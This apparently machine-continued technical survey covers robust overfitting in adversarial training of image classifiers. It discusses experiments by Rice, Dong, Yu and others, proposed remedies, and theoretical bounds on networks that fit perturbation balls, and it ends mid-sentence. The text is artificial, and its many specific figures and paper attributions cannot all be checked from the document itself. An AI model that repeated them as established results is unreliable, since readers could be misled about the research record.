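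On CIFAR-10, the error was lowest shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, then rose. Smoother schedules did not prevent the rise, and their lowest errors were higher. The rise can also start before any cut, as it did on SVHN with Euclidean balls after the ninth epoch.

On CIFAR-10, error rose only on perturbed test images. Between the best checkpoint and the end of training in the maximum norm, error on unperturbed test images fell slightly, from 13.9% to 13.4%. Overlapping perturbation balls can't explain the rise, because the balls around CIFAR-10 images of different classes don't overlap at either radius.

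The network had not just learned to resist a weak attack, as happens in catastrophic overfitting. In that failure of one-step adversarial training, robustness to multi-step attacks suddenly drops to nearly zero (*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, 2025). A stronger attack on the training images reveals catastrophic overfitting, whereas robust overfitting shows up only on test images. Rice and colleagues found robust overfitting in one-step training too, even after they chose a step size that avoided catastrophic overfitting.

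### How close training error comes to zero

Shi and colleagues write that overparameterised networks can reach "almost zero adversarial training error" while doing poorly on new data. Rice and colleagues plot robust training error but don't give numerical values. Dong, Xu and colleagues give values for a WideResNet-28-10 they trained with TRADES on the true CIFAR-10 labels in 2021. The errors in the table are calculated from their accuracies under 10-step PGD.

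| Regularisation | Robust training error | Robust test error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.35% | 62.53% |
| Weight decay | 0.47% | 61.06% |
| Dropout | 0.60% | 60.14% |
| Weight decay and dropout | 0.80% | 58.36% |
| Crops and flips | 2.97% | 54.63% |
| Crops, flips and weight decay | 2.72% | 50.84% |

"Almost zero" is a fair description of the first row, where PGD made the network misclassify about 175 of the 50,000 training images. In the last row, which is closest to common practice, the number was 1,360. The test error in that row is very close to the 50.6% that Rice and colleagues measured for a fully trained TRADES network with the same architecture, so the robust training error of their network was probably also a few per cent.

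Smaller networks fit adversarial training data less well. In *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond*, Yu, Han and colleagues (2022) trained a PreAct ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at perturbation radii from 0 to 10/255. At the radii that produced robust overfitting, a considerable proportion of training examples had a high loss. Robust error on new images can therefore start to rise long before a network has fitted the ball around every training example.

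### Width and early stopping

The capacity to fit balls does not appear to be harmful in itself, because a wider network can do better on new images. When Rice and colleagues trained a 28-layer WideResNet on CIFAR-10, increasing the width factor from 10 to 20, which gives about four times as many parameters, lowered the best robust test error from 43.2% to 41.8% and the final error from 51.4% to 48.8%. The wider network still showed robust overfitting, with a final error 7 percentage points above its best.

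As width increased from small to medium, the final test error rose and then fell, a pattern known as double descent. In ordinary training, the error tends to peak where networks become just large enough to fit the training data, but in these experiments it peaked at a width factor of about 5, well before the networks could fit all the perturbed training images.

The simplest remedy is to stop training early. Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images and kept the PreAct ResNet-18 checkpoint with the lowest robust error on them. Its robust test error was 46.9%, compared with 46.7% for the checkpoint chosen using the test set. Selection on the test set therefore explains little of the best checkpoints' performance in the earlier table.

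Early stopping also changed how researchers should interpret earlier progress. TRADES reported a robust test error of 43.4%, apparently a large advance over PGD training, using a checkpoint from shortly after the first cut in the learning rate. When Rice and colleagues stopped PGD training at its best point, the same architecture reached 42.3% under the same 20-step attack.

At every width, the best checkpoint had a higher robust training error than the final network, so early stopping leaves some balls unfitted. This alone does not show that fitting those balls causes the rise in test error, because many other things change as training continues.

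### Why a close fit is not enough to cause the rise

The effect of the radius is the clearest evidence against a simple link between fitting balls and robust overfitting. Yu, Han and colleagues found that at small radii, most training examples had low loss but robust test error did not rise. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) likewise found that robust overfitting on CIFAR-10 was much milder at 2/255 than at larger radii. A network that fits small balls closely can therefore lose less robustness than one that fits large balls only partly.

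Adding weight decay to training with crops and flips lowered robust training error only slightly, from 2.97% to 2.72%, but lowered robust test error by almost 4 percentage points. Networks that fit the training set almost equally well can therefore differ considerably in robust error on new images.

Training for much longer weakens the link further. Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, trained 28-layer WideResNets on CIFAR-10 with a fixed learning rate. In a network with width factor 5, robust test error fell, rose, and then began to fall again after about 1,000 epochs. In a medium-sized network it fell and then rose, and in a small one it only fell. Rice and colleagues had concluded that double descent and robust overfitting were separate phenomena, but almost all of their runs lasted only 200 epochs. Training for longer is still not a practical remedy, since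 early stopping reaches a low error far sooner.

So any explanation has to say what is special about the balls that a network fits at large radii, in the middle of training.

### Labels that no longer match the image

Dong, Liu and Shang propose that perturbation makes some labels wrong. They treat the true label of an image as a probability distribution. A clear photograph of a cat might have the true label "cat" with probability 1, and a perturbed copy with probability 0.9. Adversarial training gives both images the label "cat" with full certainty, and Dong, Liu and Shang count the mismatch as 10% label noise.

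For a perturbation that takes one gradient step of length r, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ, the share of noisy labels is at least

$$\frac{r}{2}(1-q)\frac{\sigma_m}{L} - \frac{r^2}{4}\sigma_M - \sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\log\frac{2}{\delta}}$$

Here q is the average true probability of the assigned labels before perturbation, L bounds how fast that probability changes with the input, and σₘ and σ_M are the probability's smallest and largest curvatures inside the balls. The bound grows with the radius at first and is larger when the original images are more ambiguous (lower q).

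The theorem is not very informative about clear images. If every label is certain, q is 1 and the bound is never positive. The proof also requires the probability of the assigned label to curve upward in every direction. This is impossible at an image whose label is certain, because the probability is already at its maximum. The bound also eventually falls as the balls get larger, because its second term grows with the square of the radius.

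This kind of noise also differs from ordinary labelling mistakes. If the perturbed image of a cat still most likely shows a cat, a network that fits the label is overconfident but not wrong. *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020) found that fitting incorrect labels makes networks more vulnerable to attack, but that result does not necessarily apply to overconfidence.

The experiments are more persuasive than the theorem. Dong, Liu and Shang perturbed 5,000 CIFAR-10 images once, using an adversarially trained network, and then trained a new network on these fixed images in the ordinary way. At a radius of 16/255, test error fell and then clearly rose. It did not rise when they left the images unperturbed or added Gaussian noise with a radius as large as 80/255.

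This training set contained single points rather than balls, so a similar kind of overfitting can arise without balls to fit. The Gaussian control rules out the size of the perturbation as the cause. But adversarial perturbations also differ from noise in direction, because they move an image toward what a network recognises as another class. The experiment does not show whether the rise comes from labels that have become less certain or from misleading features that the network learns to associate with the wrong class.

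Dong, Liu and Shang also changed the labels. They trained one network adversarially, then used its predicted probabilities on perturbed images as part of the labels for a second network. On CIFAR-10, they softened the predictions mildly, then made each new label 80% prediction and 20% original label. If an image is labeled "cat" and the softened prediction gives "cat" a probability of 0.5, the new label gives it 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.6.

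With the new labels, final robust accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 41.42% to 48.80%, and the drop from the best checkpoint to the final one shrank from 5.93 to 0.25 percentage points. The drop also almost disappeared on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet.

A network trained on the new labels can still classify whole balls correctly. If "cat" remains the most likely class, a network that matches the label exactly predicts "cat". The only difference is that training no longer pushes the network toward full confidence everywhere in the ball.

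### Hard examples or easy ones

Dong, Xu and colleagues also attribute robust overfitting to labels that are too certain, but they focus on images close to the boundary between classes. The network should not be confident about the worst inputs in the balls around these images. It fits easy images first and these hard ones later, after the learning rate falls. On their account, fitting the hard ones causes robust overfitting.

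Two networks trained from different random starts gave similar rankings of all the training images by adversarial loss, which suggests that hardness belongs to the images and not to one training run. The rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.85, meaning that the same image was harder for both networks in about 92% of pairs.

Their remedy, temporal ensembling, keeps a running average of the network's predictions for each image and penalises predictions on the perturbed image that differ from it. For an image with two possible classes and an average prediction of 0.6 for the true class, the ordinary loss would push the prediction toward 1. With the penalty at full strength, the combined loss is lowest when the prediction is about 0.61. The average can still rise, but slowly.

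This raised the final accuracy of a ResNet-18 under 10-step PGD from 44.92% to 54.83%. Label smoothing, which lowers the certainty of every label by the same amount, reached only 48.90%. So it seems to matter which images the network becomes less certain about.

Yu, Han and colleagues blame examples with a low loss, which sounds like the opposite explanation. They tested it by removing examples from training at a radius of 8/255:

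- When they removed examples with a high loss at about epoch 100, robust overfitting remained.
- When they removed examples with a low loss from the start of training, it disappeared.
- When they separated the low-loss examples into those that were already easy before epoch 100 and those whose loss became low only afterwards, the second group turned out to be mainly responsible.

They obtained similar results for the first two removals on CIFAR-100 and SVHN, with a wider network, and with Euclidean balls.

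The last experiment helps reconcile the two accounts. Examples whose loss becomes low only after epoch 100 were harder before then, so the network fitted them late. Dong, Xu and colleagues classify such examples by their initial difficulty, while Yu, Han and colleagues classify them by their loss after the network has fitted them.

It is still unclear whether the hardest examples are the main cause of robust overfitting. Yu, Han and colleagues removed examples with losses in a fixed high range at about epoch 100, and this didn't stop the rise, as it should have if those examples were the main cause. But Dong, Xu and colleagues tested co-teaching, in which two networks filter out suspect examples for each other throughout training, and the drop in accuracy under 10-step PGD shrank from 7.72 to 0.75 percentage points. Both results may hold, since the two methods could differ in whether they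 remove examples of moderate difficulty.

None of these removals shows why the late-fitted examples do harm, because removing an example takes away both its ball and its label. A more direct test would soften the labels of only the late-fitted examples. If robust overfitting disappeared, the certainty of those labels would be the likely cause. If it remained, the shape of the boundary needed to fit their balls would be a more likely cause.

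*Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) reports that hard examples become more difficult to learn as the perturbation radius grows, and that adversarial training learns them mainly by memorisation.

### Remedies that work by preventing the fit

Yu, Han and colleagues based two training methods on their finding. Both make it harder for the network to fit examples with a loss of 1.5 or less, and don't interfere with the others. A loss of 1.5 corresponds to a probability of 0.22 for the true class, so the methods take effect well before the network is confident.

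The better of the two uses weight perturbation. Before each update, it finds a small change to the weights that raises the loss on the low-loss examples, and computes the gradient at the changed weights. The network then has to fit those examples even when its weights change slightly. An earlier method, adversarial weight perturbation, does the same using all examples.

Weight perturbation prevents a close fit. *Boundary Adversarial Examples Against Adversarial Overfitting* (2022) examined a ResNet-18 trained for 200 epochs on CIFAR-10 with the low-loss version of this method. Only 20% of training examples had a loss below 0.5, which corresponds to a true-class probability above 0.61, and the average true-class probability was about 0.4. Combining the method with temporal ensembling did not further improve robust accuracy, which would be expected if both work by limiting how confidently the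 network fits its training examples.

The other method by Yu, Han and colleagues, loss scaling, scales the loss of each easy example up to 1.5. An example with a loss of 0.1 therefore gets a gradient 15 times as large, and the resulting steps are too big for the network to fit the training data closely. Final accuracy under 20-step PGD rose from 44.43% to 56.87%, but accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 42.08% to 26.93%, so loss scaling had made the network harder to attack with PGD without making it more robust.

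The table compares remedies using 2021 and 2022 results on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255, with AutoAttack and ResNet-18-type networks. The three papers' figures for plain PGD training differ by less than a percentage point, so comparing their results is reasonable.

| Training method | Source | Accuracy at best checkpoint | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PGD training | Dong, Xu and colleagues | 47.74% | 41.84% |
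| Label smoothing | Dong, Xu and colleagues | 49.02% | 44.39% |
| Co-teaching | Dong, Xu and colleagues | 49.60% | 48.49% |
| Temporal ensembling | Dong, Xu and colleagues | 50.59% | 49.62% |
| Labels from an earlier network | Dong, Liu and Shang | 49.05% | 48.80% |
| Weight perturbation, all examples | Yu, Han and colleagues | 49.94% | 49.69% |
| Weight perturbation, low-loss examples | Yu, Han and colleagues | 50.70% | 50.32% |
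| Loss scaling | Yu, Han and colleagues | 28.12% | 26.93% |

The best methods gain 7 to 9 percentage points over plain training run to the end, but only 1 to 3 over plain training with early stopping. Most of their benefit on a small network therefore comes from preventing a decline that early stopping would also prevent.

Restricting the fit too much can also reduce accuracy. When Yu, Han and colleagues raised the threshold above 1.5, the gap between best and final accuracy kept shrinking, but accuracy fell and training sometimes collapsed. Similarly, when Rice and colleagues strongly penalized large weights, training and test error became almost identical, but both were high.

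### Augmentation and additional images

In experiments by Dong, Xu and colleagues, random crops and flips lowered robust test error from 62.53% to 54.63%, although the network still fitted about 97% of the training images under PGD. The crops and flips seem to affect which function the network learns more than whether it fits the balls around the training images.

Stronger data augmentation helped less than early stopping. Rice and colleagues tried cutout, which masks a square patch of each image, and mixup, which trains on weighted averages of two images and their labels. Final robust test error was 48.8% with cutout and 49.1% with mixup, compared with 46.9% from early stopping alone. Robust error still rose during training with cutout, while with mixup it mostly kept falling, though the curve was noisy.

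More data was the only remedy in their experiments that clearly beat early stopping. They added 500,000 unlabelled images from TinyImages and labelled them with an ordinary classifier. Robust test error no longer rose steadily, and the best checkpoint reached 40.2%. The final error averaged 47.1%, but it still varied by almost 10 percentage points after training error had levelled off. Sampling 10,000 test images would give a standard error of only about half a point, so the network itself must have kept changing.

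Half of each training batch came from the added images. Over 200 epochs, the network trains on each CIFAR-10 image 200 times but on each added image only about 20 times. It therefore has less opportunity to memorise the added balls one by one, but the method does not prevent it from fitting them.

Images from a generative model can extend this much further, because their number has no fixed limit. If a network were trained on each image only once, its loss on every new batch would measure its performance on unseen images from the same source. No gap could then open between training loss and test loss on that source, so robust overfitting in the usual sense could not occur. The network could fit the images well only by generalising well, so a large set would prevent overfitting without preventing a good fit. The generated images would still have to resemble real ones closely enough for the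 robustness to carry over.

### Work and robust accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have not agreed on what causes robust overfitting. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) still describes it as a central failure of adversarial training that early stopping and weight averaging only partly alleviate. It lists sharp loss landscapes and the memorisation of non-robust examples as the main suspected causes.

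*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) looks for the cause of robust overfitting in the training objective. The usual attack searches the ball around a training example for the input with the highest cross-entropy. With more than two classes, the network may classify that input correctly and still misclassify another one in the ball. Suppose the network gives one input probabilities of 0.35 for the true class and 0.33 and 0.32 for two others. It classifies this input correctly, with a loss of 1.05. It gives another input in the same ball 0.45 for the true class and 0.55 for a wrong one, so it misclassifies that input with a loss of only 0.80. An attack that maximizes cross-entropy would choose the first input over the second and miss the error.

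The proposed method instead searches for the input where a wrong class beats the true one by the largest margin. The paper claims in one passage that this eliminates robust overfitting, and in another only that it mitigates it. If the stronger claim holds, it would count against explanations that attribute robust overfitting to overconfident labels, because the method changes the attack and not the labels.

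Robust accuracy has risen well above the figures for ResNet-18. *Auto-ART* (2026) uses ten CIFAR-10 networks from a March 2026 snapshot of RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests networks with AutoAttack at a radius of 8/255. One of them, a WideResNet-70-16, has a robust accuracy of 66.10% and classifies 88.74% of unperturbed images correctly. Another, a much smaller WideResNet-28-10, has a robust accuracy of 64.58%. The best robust accuracy on the leaderboard at that date may well have been higher than 66.10%.

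Even the most robust networks lose some ordinary accuracy. *VanillaBench* (2026) compared the ten most robust networks in each of its categories with networks trained without a defence. On unperturbed images, the robust networks were 4.6 to 15.1 percentage points less accurate than the median undefended network.

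## Whether a network that fits every ball can generalise

Networks that nearly fit the balls around their training images still misclassify a large share of new images under attack. Two theoretical papers seem to disagree about whether this is avoidable. Li and colleagues prove that a network of moderate size can fit the training balls, but that a low robust test error can require a network whose size grows exponentially with the input dimension d. Shi and colleagues prove that infinitely many networks whose parameter count grows only linearly with N both fit the training balls and have a small robust test error.

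### A distribution that hides its labels

Li and colleagues build their hard example on a grid with K points per side in the first d − 1 coordinates, where K is 1/(2s) rounded down. The grid points can be labelled +1 or −1 in any pattern. The last coordinate is slightly above 1/2 for points labelled +1 and slightly below for points labelled −1.

Without perturbations, a linear classifier can label every point correctly from the last coordinate alone. But a small perturbation can set that coordinate to exactly 1/2, and then the label can be determined only from the point's position on the grid. A robust classifier therefore has to fit the whole pattern of labels on the grid.

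There are K^(d−1) grid points. Suppose that for every pattern, some network with M parameters is robust. Li and colleagues combine all these networks into one architecture with about M³ parameters, which must shatter the grid points. Since its VC dimension is at most about the square of its size, M⁶ must be at least about K^(d−1), so

$$M \;\ge\; c\,K^{(d-1)/6}$$

for some constant c. A more careful count gives the same order even if the networks may fail on a small constant fraction of the points. The argument also works for sigmoid networks and any other models whose VC dimension is at most polynomial in the number of parameters.

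With CIFAR-10's dimension and separation, K is 4. The grid has about 10¹⁸⁴⁹ points, and the bound is about 10³⁰⁸ parameters, ignoring constants.

Solving this problem would take more training data as well as a larger network. If the pattern is random, then without the last coordinate, 50,000 training examples give no information about the labels of the other grid points. Any learning method would then have a robust test error of about one half or more.

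Li and colleagues also show that if the classes are only known to be separated, not necessarily by a hyperplane, even ordinary classification can require a network of exponential size. Real networks classify unperturbed images well, so images must have more structure than separation alone.

One candidate is low intrinsic dimension. Images may lie near a curved surface, or manifold, of dimension k much smaller than d. Li and colleagues prove that the necessary size can then still grow exponentially, but with k instead of d. Their lower bound for the maximum norm is of order

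$$\big(2s\sqrt{d/k}\big)^{-k/2}$$

The bound is weak when k is small. Li and colleagues cite a study that reduced MNIST images to about 10 dimensions. With k = 10 and MNIST's separation, the expression in brackets is about 6.5, so the bound is below 1 parameter and rules out no network. At CIFAR-10's separation, the bound exceeds 1 only if k is above about 138, and it reaches 10⁸ parameters at k = 200.

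Their matching upper bound, whose exponent is of order k log d, applies only to perturbations that stay on the manifold. An attack that changes pixels freely can move an image off the manifold.

### A smooth target

Shi and colleagues consider two classes and inputs in the unit cube. Let p(x) be the probability that an input x has the label +1. Their main theorem has five premises:

- The density of the inputs is bounded above and below on the region they occupy.
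- Inputs for which +1 is the likelier label are at least 2r, in the maximum norm, from those for which −1 is likelier.
- p(x) differs from 1/2 by more than some ζ > 0 everywhere.
- p is smooth, with bounded derivatives up to order α.
- The radius r is less than q/3, where q is half the smallest distance between any two training points, including points with the same label.

They then write down a network that fits the training balls:

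$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^N y_i\,\Gamma_i(x) + g(x)\Big(1-\sum_{i=1}^N \Gamma_i(x)\Big)$$

Γᵢ is a bump that equals 1 in the ball around xᵢ and falls to 0 just outside it, and g is a network that approximates 2p(x) − 1, which is positive where +1 is the more likely label. The output is exactly yᵢ inside the ball around xᵢ and close to g(x) away from the training balls, where it has the right sign because g's error is smaller than the confidence margin. The edge of each bump can have any small width, so there are infinitely many such networks.

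The number of parameters is of order

$$\zeta^{-d/\alpha}\log(1/\zeta) + N$$

For a fixed distribution, the first term does not depend on N, so Shi and colleagues call the growth linear. But that term can be enormous. If the likelier label always has a probability of at least 0.9, then ζ is about 0.4, and at CIFAR-10's dimension the first term is about 10¹²²² for α = 1. It falls below 10,000 only when α is above 300.

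The number of parameters is linear in N only if we treat d as fixed, and the constants that depend on d are large. Each bump uses four ReLU units per coordinate, or about 12d parameters per training point. For CIFAR-10, that comes to 1.84 billion parameters, about the same as the published count for Yu and colleagues' exact-label network. The network g comes from a 2017 theorem by Dmitry Yarotsky, whose proof places a polynomial at every point of a grid over the cube. Even the coarsest grid has 2ᵈ corners, or about 10⁹²⁵ for d = 3,072.

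### Why both results hold

| | Li and colleagues | Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Which distributions | At least one | All that meet the premises |
| Separated classes | Yes | Yes |
| Labels | Certain | Likelier label has probability above 1/2 + ζ |
| How labels vary with the input | Any pattern on a fine grid | Smoothly, with α bounded derivatives |
| Inputs | A finite set of points | A density bounded above and below |
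| Size | At least order K^((d−1)/6) for low robust error | Order N for small robust error, with d and the distribution fixed |

Shi and colleagues attribute their lower parameter count to smoothness and confident labels. However, the labels in Li and colleagues' example are certain, so a lack of confidence cannot explain why it is hard. Confidence determines how accurately g must approximate its target, and the number of parameters needed for that accuracy depends on smoothness.

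The grid pattern is expensive because it is not smooth. To follow an arbitrary pattern, p has to rise or fall within the grid spacing 1/K, which makes its derivatives of order α about Kᵅ in size. Approximating such a function to accuracy ζ costs the same as approximating one with derivatives of size 1 to accuracy ζ/Kᵅ. The first term in the parameter count becomes

$$\big(K^{\alpha}/\zeta\big)^{d/\alpha} = K^d\,\zeta^{-d/\alpha}$$

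and the exponential dependence on d returns, however large α is.

The example also violates the density premise, because a finite set of points has no density. Replacing each point with a tiny cube would satisfy the premise, though with a larger constant, so smoothness is the more important difference.

Smoothness must also hold across the gaps between the classes. Since p is continuous and never near 1/2, inputs from the two classes cannot lie in one connected region. A function that is constant on each region is smooth there, but g has to approximate an extension of that function to the whole cube.

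Nobody has measured how smooth such an extension would be for natural images, so we can't tell from these theorems which of the two cases natural images resemble more.

### How much harm a memorised label can do

Some training labels are wrong, meaning that they differ from the more likely class. A network with zero adversarial loss must give such a label to the whole ball of radius r around its training point, so it misclassifies new inputs inside that ball. An attack can also move an input by up to r from outside the ball into it, so a wrong label can cause robust errors up to 2r from its training point.

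In the unit square with r = 0.01, one wrong label causes ordinary classification errors across a square of area 0.0004 and robust classification errors across a square of area 0.0016. In d dimensions the volumes are (2r)ᵈ and (4r)ᵈ, so the second is 2ᵈ times the first.

Shi and colleagues' bounds follow from these volumes. For a uniform density, the robust error of their networks exceeds the lowest possible robust error by at most

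$$3\,\big((4+2C_0)\,r\big)^d N$$

where C₀ is any number between 0 and 1 that sets the width of the bumps' edges. The corresponding bound for ordinary error has 2 in place of both 3 and 4. They also prove that every network of this size that fits the balls exactly has an excess robust error of at least 2ζE(4r)ᵈN, where E is the share of wrong labels. They conclude that a gap between robust and ordinary error is inevitable.

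For CIFAR-10 at r = 8/255, the factor (4r)ᵈN is about 10⁻²⁷⁶⁴, so the inevitable gap is far too small to observe, while the actual robust test error is around 50%. The bound goes from negligible to useless over a narrow range of r. The factor is still about 10⁻⁵⁰ at r = 0.24, but it is 50,000 at r = 0.25.

Images do not fill the cube uniformly. A higher density would raise the upper bounds in proportion, but it would have to be more than 10²⁷⁰⁰ times as high to matter. If images instead filled a unit cube with k dimensions, (4r)ᵏN would exceed 1 only for k up to 5.

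The distances that Yang and colleagues report allow a more direct test, with no assumption about density. Two balls of radius 8/255 can meet only if their centres are within 0.063 of each other, but every CIFAR-10 test image is at least 0.220 from any training image with a different label. So no test ball meets a training ball with a different label, and fitting the training balls cannot by itself force any errors on the test set.

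The errors must come from the network's output outside the training balls. In Shi and colleagues' network, each memorised label affects the output only within its ball and a thin edge around it. Training does not enforce this limit, so a label that the network fits late may change its output over a much larger region.

Their results for regression have a similar limitation. With suitable smoothness, some networks fit every ball and have near-optimal ordinary error. However, the optimal error shrinks like N^(−2α/(2α+d)). For α = 2 at CIFAR-10's dimension and size, this is a reduction of only 1.4%. Their bound on robust squared error also contains a term of order √d·r that accounts for how much the target can change within a ball. At r = 8/255 this term is 1.74 before constants, while always predicting zero for labels of ±1 gives a squared error of 1.

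### The radius condition on real data

The fifth premise, r < q/3, requires any two training points to be more than 6r apart, which is 0.188 at r = 8/255. CIFAR-10 images with different labels meet this requirement because they are at least 0.212 apart, but the premise also applies to images with the same label.

Shi and colleagues argue that the condition can hold in high dimensions because q is at most N^(−1/d), which is nearly 1 for CIFAR-10. But an upper limit on q can't show that q is large enough. This limit is also loose, because two points in the unit cube are at most 1 apart in the maximum norm, so q is at most 0.5.

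Yang and colleagues' random labels provide a better check. With these labels, the closest differently labelled pair of CIFAR-10 training images was 0.125 apart. Any pair that close must share a true label. So q is at most 0.0625, and the theorem covers only radii below about 0.021, or 5.3/255, which excludes the usual radius for CIFAR-10.

| Dataset | Radius r | Distance the theorem requires (6r) | A distance found between two training images |
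|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.231 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 0.188 | 0.125 |
| SVHN | 8/255 | 0.188 | 0.012 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.03 | 0.000 |

The condition fails on all four datasets, but it is probably not essential. The construction mainly needs the bumps not to overlap, and r < q ensures this if their edges are thin. Bumps with the same label could overlap if the network took their maximum instead of their sum, as Yu and colleagues' exact-label network does.

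### The same construction with a fragile classifier

*On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (Li and Li, 2023) uses almost the same formula to reach the opposite outcome. It replaces g with a classifier that is accurate on unperturbed inputs but not robust. The combined network fits every training ball and classifies new inputs correctly, but it is still easy to attack on those new inputs. Adversarially trained image classifiers behave in roughly this way.

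If the fragile classifier has polynomially many parameters in d, the combined network needs only Nd more, up to logarithmic factors. Li and Li also show that a truly robust classifier can need exponentially many parameters, even when a small accurate classifier exists. They suggest that this difference in size may lead training to the fragile solution.

In their proof, they state that the balls around all training points are disjoint, although they assume separation only between points with different labels. This matters little because overlapping balls with the same label push the output in the same direction.

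The size argument does not explain robust overfitting well. Rice and colleagues' WideResNet was more robust partway through training than at the end. A network of that size can therefore represent a more robust function than the one it ended with, although the earlier function fitted fewer of the training balls. Size was not the obstacle for Yang and colleagues' network either, since it resisted PGD on nearly all the CIFAR-10 test images once they included those images in training.

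Li and Li go further by analysing training itself in a simplified setting. Each input consists of several patches, exactly one of which carries a signal that reveals the label. They train a two-layer convolutional network whose width is of order Nd. Training passes through three stages and provably ends with a network that memorises the training balls but is not robust on new inputs.

Fu and Wang (2023), in *Theoretical Analysis of Robust Overfitting for Wide DNNs*, describe the mechanism as memorising the random noise in each training example. They object that the analysis covers only shallow networks and does not explain why a network would lose robustness it had already gained.

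### Long training of very wide networks

Fu and Wang offer their own explanation for that loss. They study fully connected networks of any depth, trained with squared error, as the width tends to infinity. In this limit, the network behaves as a linear function of its weights, as in the lazy regime. They replace the perturbation ball with a search that starts at the training point and follows the gradient for a fixed time, at a speed that controls the strength of the attack.

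In their simplified equations, the attack direction stays the same as in the untrained network. Let u be the vector of errors f(xᵢ) − yᵢ at the unperturbed training points. The search turns u into Au, where A is a matrix that depends on the strength of the attack and on how steep the initial network is. Training then follows

$$\frac{d f(x)}{dt} = -\,\Theta(x,X)\,A\,u$$

where X stands for all the training points and Θ is the neural tangent kernel. With A equal to the identity matrix, this is ordinary training.

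The equation explains their main result. Every update adds a combination of the same N kernel functions, one for each training point. Only one such combination brings all the errors at the training points to zero, and both adversarial and ordinary training end there. The attack changes how fast training corrects different errors, so the network can be more robust partway through. But this effect fades, and after enough training the network is the same as one trained without the attack.

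Fu and Wang call this degeneration and believe it is the main cause of robust overfitting. But it depends heavily on their version of the attack. Once the output at a training point equals its label, the squared loss has zero gradient there, so their attack stays at the centre of the ball. Practical PGD usually starts at a random point and takes fixed-size steps, so it can still find errors elsewhere in the ball.

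The final network in their theory fits the training points but not necessarily the balls around them. The networks that Dong, Xu and colleagues trained on the true labels do not match this description, because they resisted PGD on nearly all their training images. If adversarial training had degenerated into ordinary training, the networks would have been easy to attack on the training images as well.

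Fu and Wang also designed an algorithm, Adv-NTK, that directly optimises the matrix behind this effect. It made infinitely wide networks about as robust as finite-width networks. This result supports their claim that the matrix influences robustness, but it is weaker evidence that ordinary networks lose robustness because the matrix's effect fades.

### When memorising noise is harmless

Benign overfitting means a model fits noisy training labels exactly and still does well on new data. Chen, Cao and Gu (2021), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification*, prove that it can also occur under adversarial training. Their data come from a mixture of two sub-Gaussian distributions, whose tails fall at least as fast as a Gaussian's. If the perturbations are moderate, an adversarially trained linear classifier fits the noisy labels exactly and still has near-optimal error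 on new data, with or without an attack.

A calculation shows how this is possible and why the radius matters. Suppose each input is x = yμ + ξ, where y is the true label, μ is a fixed vector of length 20 and ξ is standard Gaussian noise in 100,000 dimensions. We draw 100 training points and flip the labels of 10. The classifier's weight vector w is the sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by its possibly flipped label.

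The signal adds up to 80μ, which has length 1,600. The noise vectors are nearly perpendicular to one another, and their sum has length about 3,162, so w has length about 3,544. A new input has an average score of 80 × 20² = 32,000 in favour of its true label. An attack of Euclidean radius r lowers the score by about 3,544r, so a radius of about 9 reduces the average score to zero.

A training point with a flipped label scores about 68,000 in favour of the wrong label, because w contains that point's own noise vector. The classifier therefore still fits every training ball at radii well above 9.

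| Euclidean radius r | Training balls fitted, including flipped labels | Robust test error | Robust test error if w = μ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | All 100 | 0.003% | Practically 0 |
| 9 | All 100 | About 50% | Practically 0 |
| 12 | All 100 | 99.9% | Practically 0 |

The same classifier fits every training ball in all three rows, but it generalises only in the first. A robust classifier exists at all three radii, since using μ as the weight vector would work. The training balls are also well separated, because the training points are about 450 apart. The memorised noise adds no signal but makes w more than twice as long, so an attack of the same size can change the classifier's output more.

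We chose the weights in this example by a formula, but Chen and colleagues prove their result for classifiers trained adversarially. According to *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026), Wang, Zhang and Arora extended the analysis to two-layer networks in 2024. They proved that adversarial training can reach a near-optimal robust test error with either smooth or non-smooth activation functions.

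Ordinary training can overfit in a way that is benign for clean error but still reduces robustness. Hao and Zhang (2024), in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, study linear regression with more parameters than examples. They prove that when overfitting is benign, the solution with the smallest weights that fits the data is always vulnerable to attack, even if the true function is robust. Under suitable conditions, penalizing large weights by any amount cannot make both the clean and the adversarial error small. They find the same for two-layer networks in the lazy regime.

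These results don't contradict those of Chen and colleagues, who study classification and train against the attack. But neither setting closely resembles natural images. The theory of benign overfitting shows that a network can memorise its training data robustly and still generalise, but the networks in Rice and colleagues' experiments lost robustness on test data as they fitted the training balls more closely.

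### The loss function and the choice of solution

The loss can also determine which solutions count as minima. *Generalizability of Neural Networks Minimizing Empirical Risk Based on Expressive Ability* (Yu, Miao and colleagues, 2025) studies ordinary training of two-layer networks whose weights lie between −1 and 1. Suppose that a network of width W₀ can classify the whole distribution with a positive margin. Then, for a fixed dimension and margin, every network much wider than W₀ that minimises cross-entropy on the training set generalises well to unperturbed inputs, provided that N is large compared with W₀².

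For losses that reach their minimum at a finite output, such as squared loss and hinge loss, they prove by contrast that there is a distribution on which, for any number of training examples, a wide enough network can minimise the loss and still be right at most half the time. Once such a loss is zero, the training objective places no further constraint on the network. Cross-entropy keeps falling as the margin grows, so a network with bounded weights has to use those weights to increase the margin.

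The adversarial hinge and squared losses can also be exactly zero, so they leave the network similarly unconstrained outside the balls. Yu, Miao and colleagues do not prove an adversarial version of their result for cross-entropy. Such a theorem would show whether all minimisers are robust on new data or only some.

They do prove an upper limit on robust accuracy after ordinary training. It applies when a network of width W₀ can fit the training points with margin c₀, but for some perturbed copy of the data, no network of that width can achieve an average margin above a much smaller c₁ on the original and perturbed points together. Every wider network that minimises the ordinary loss then has a robust test error of at least about

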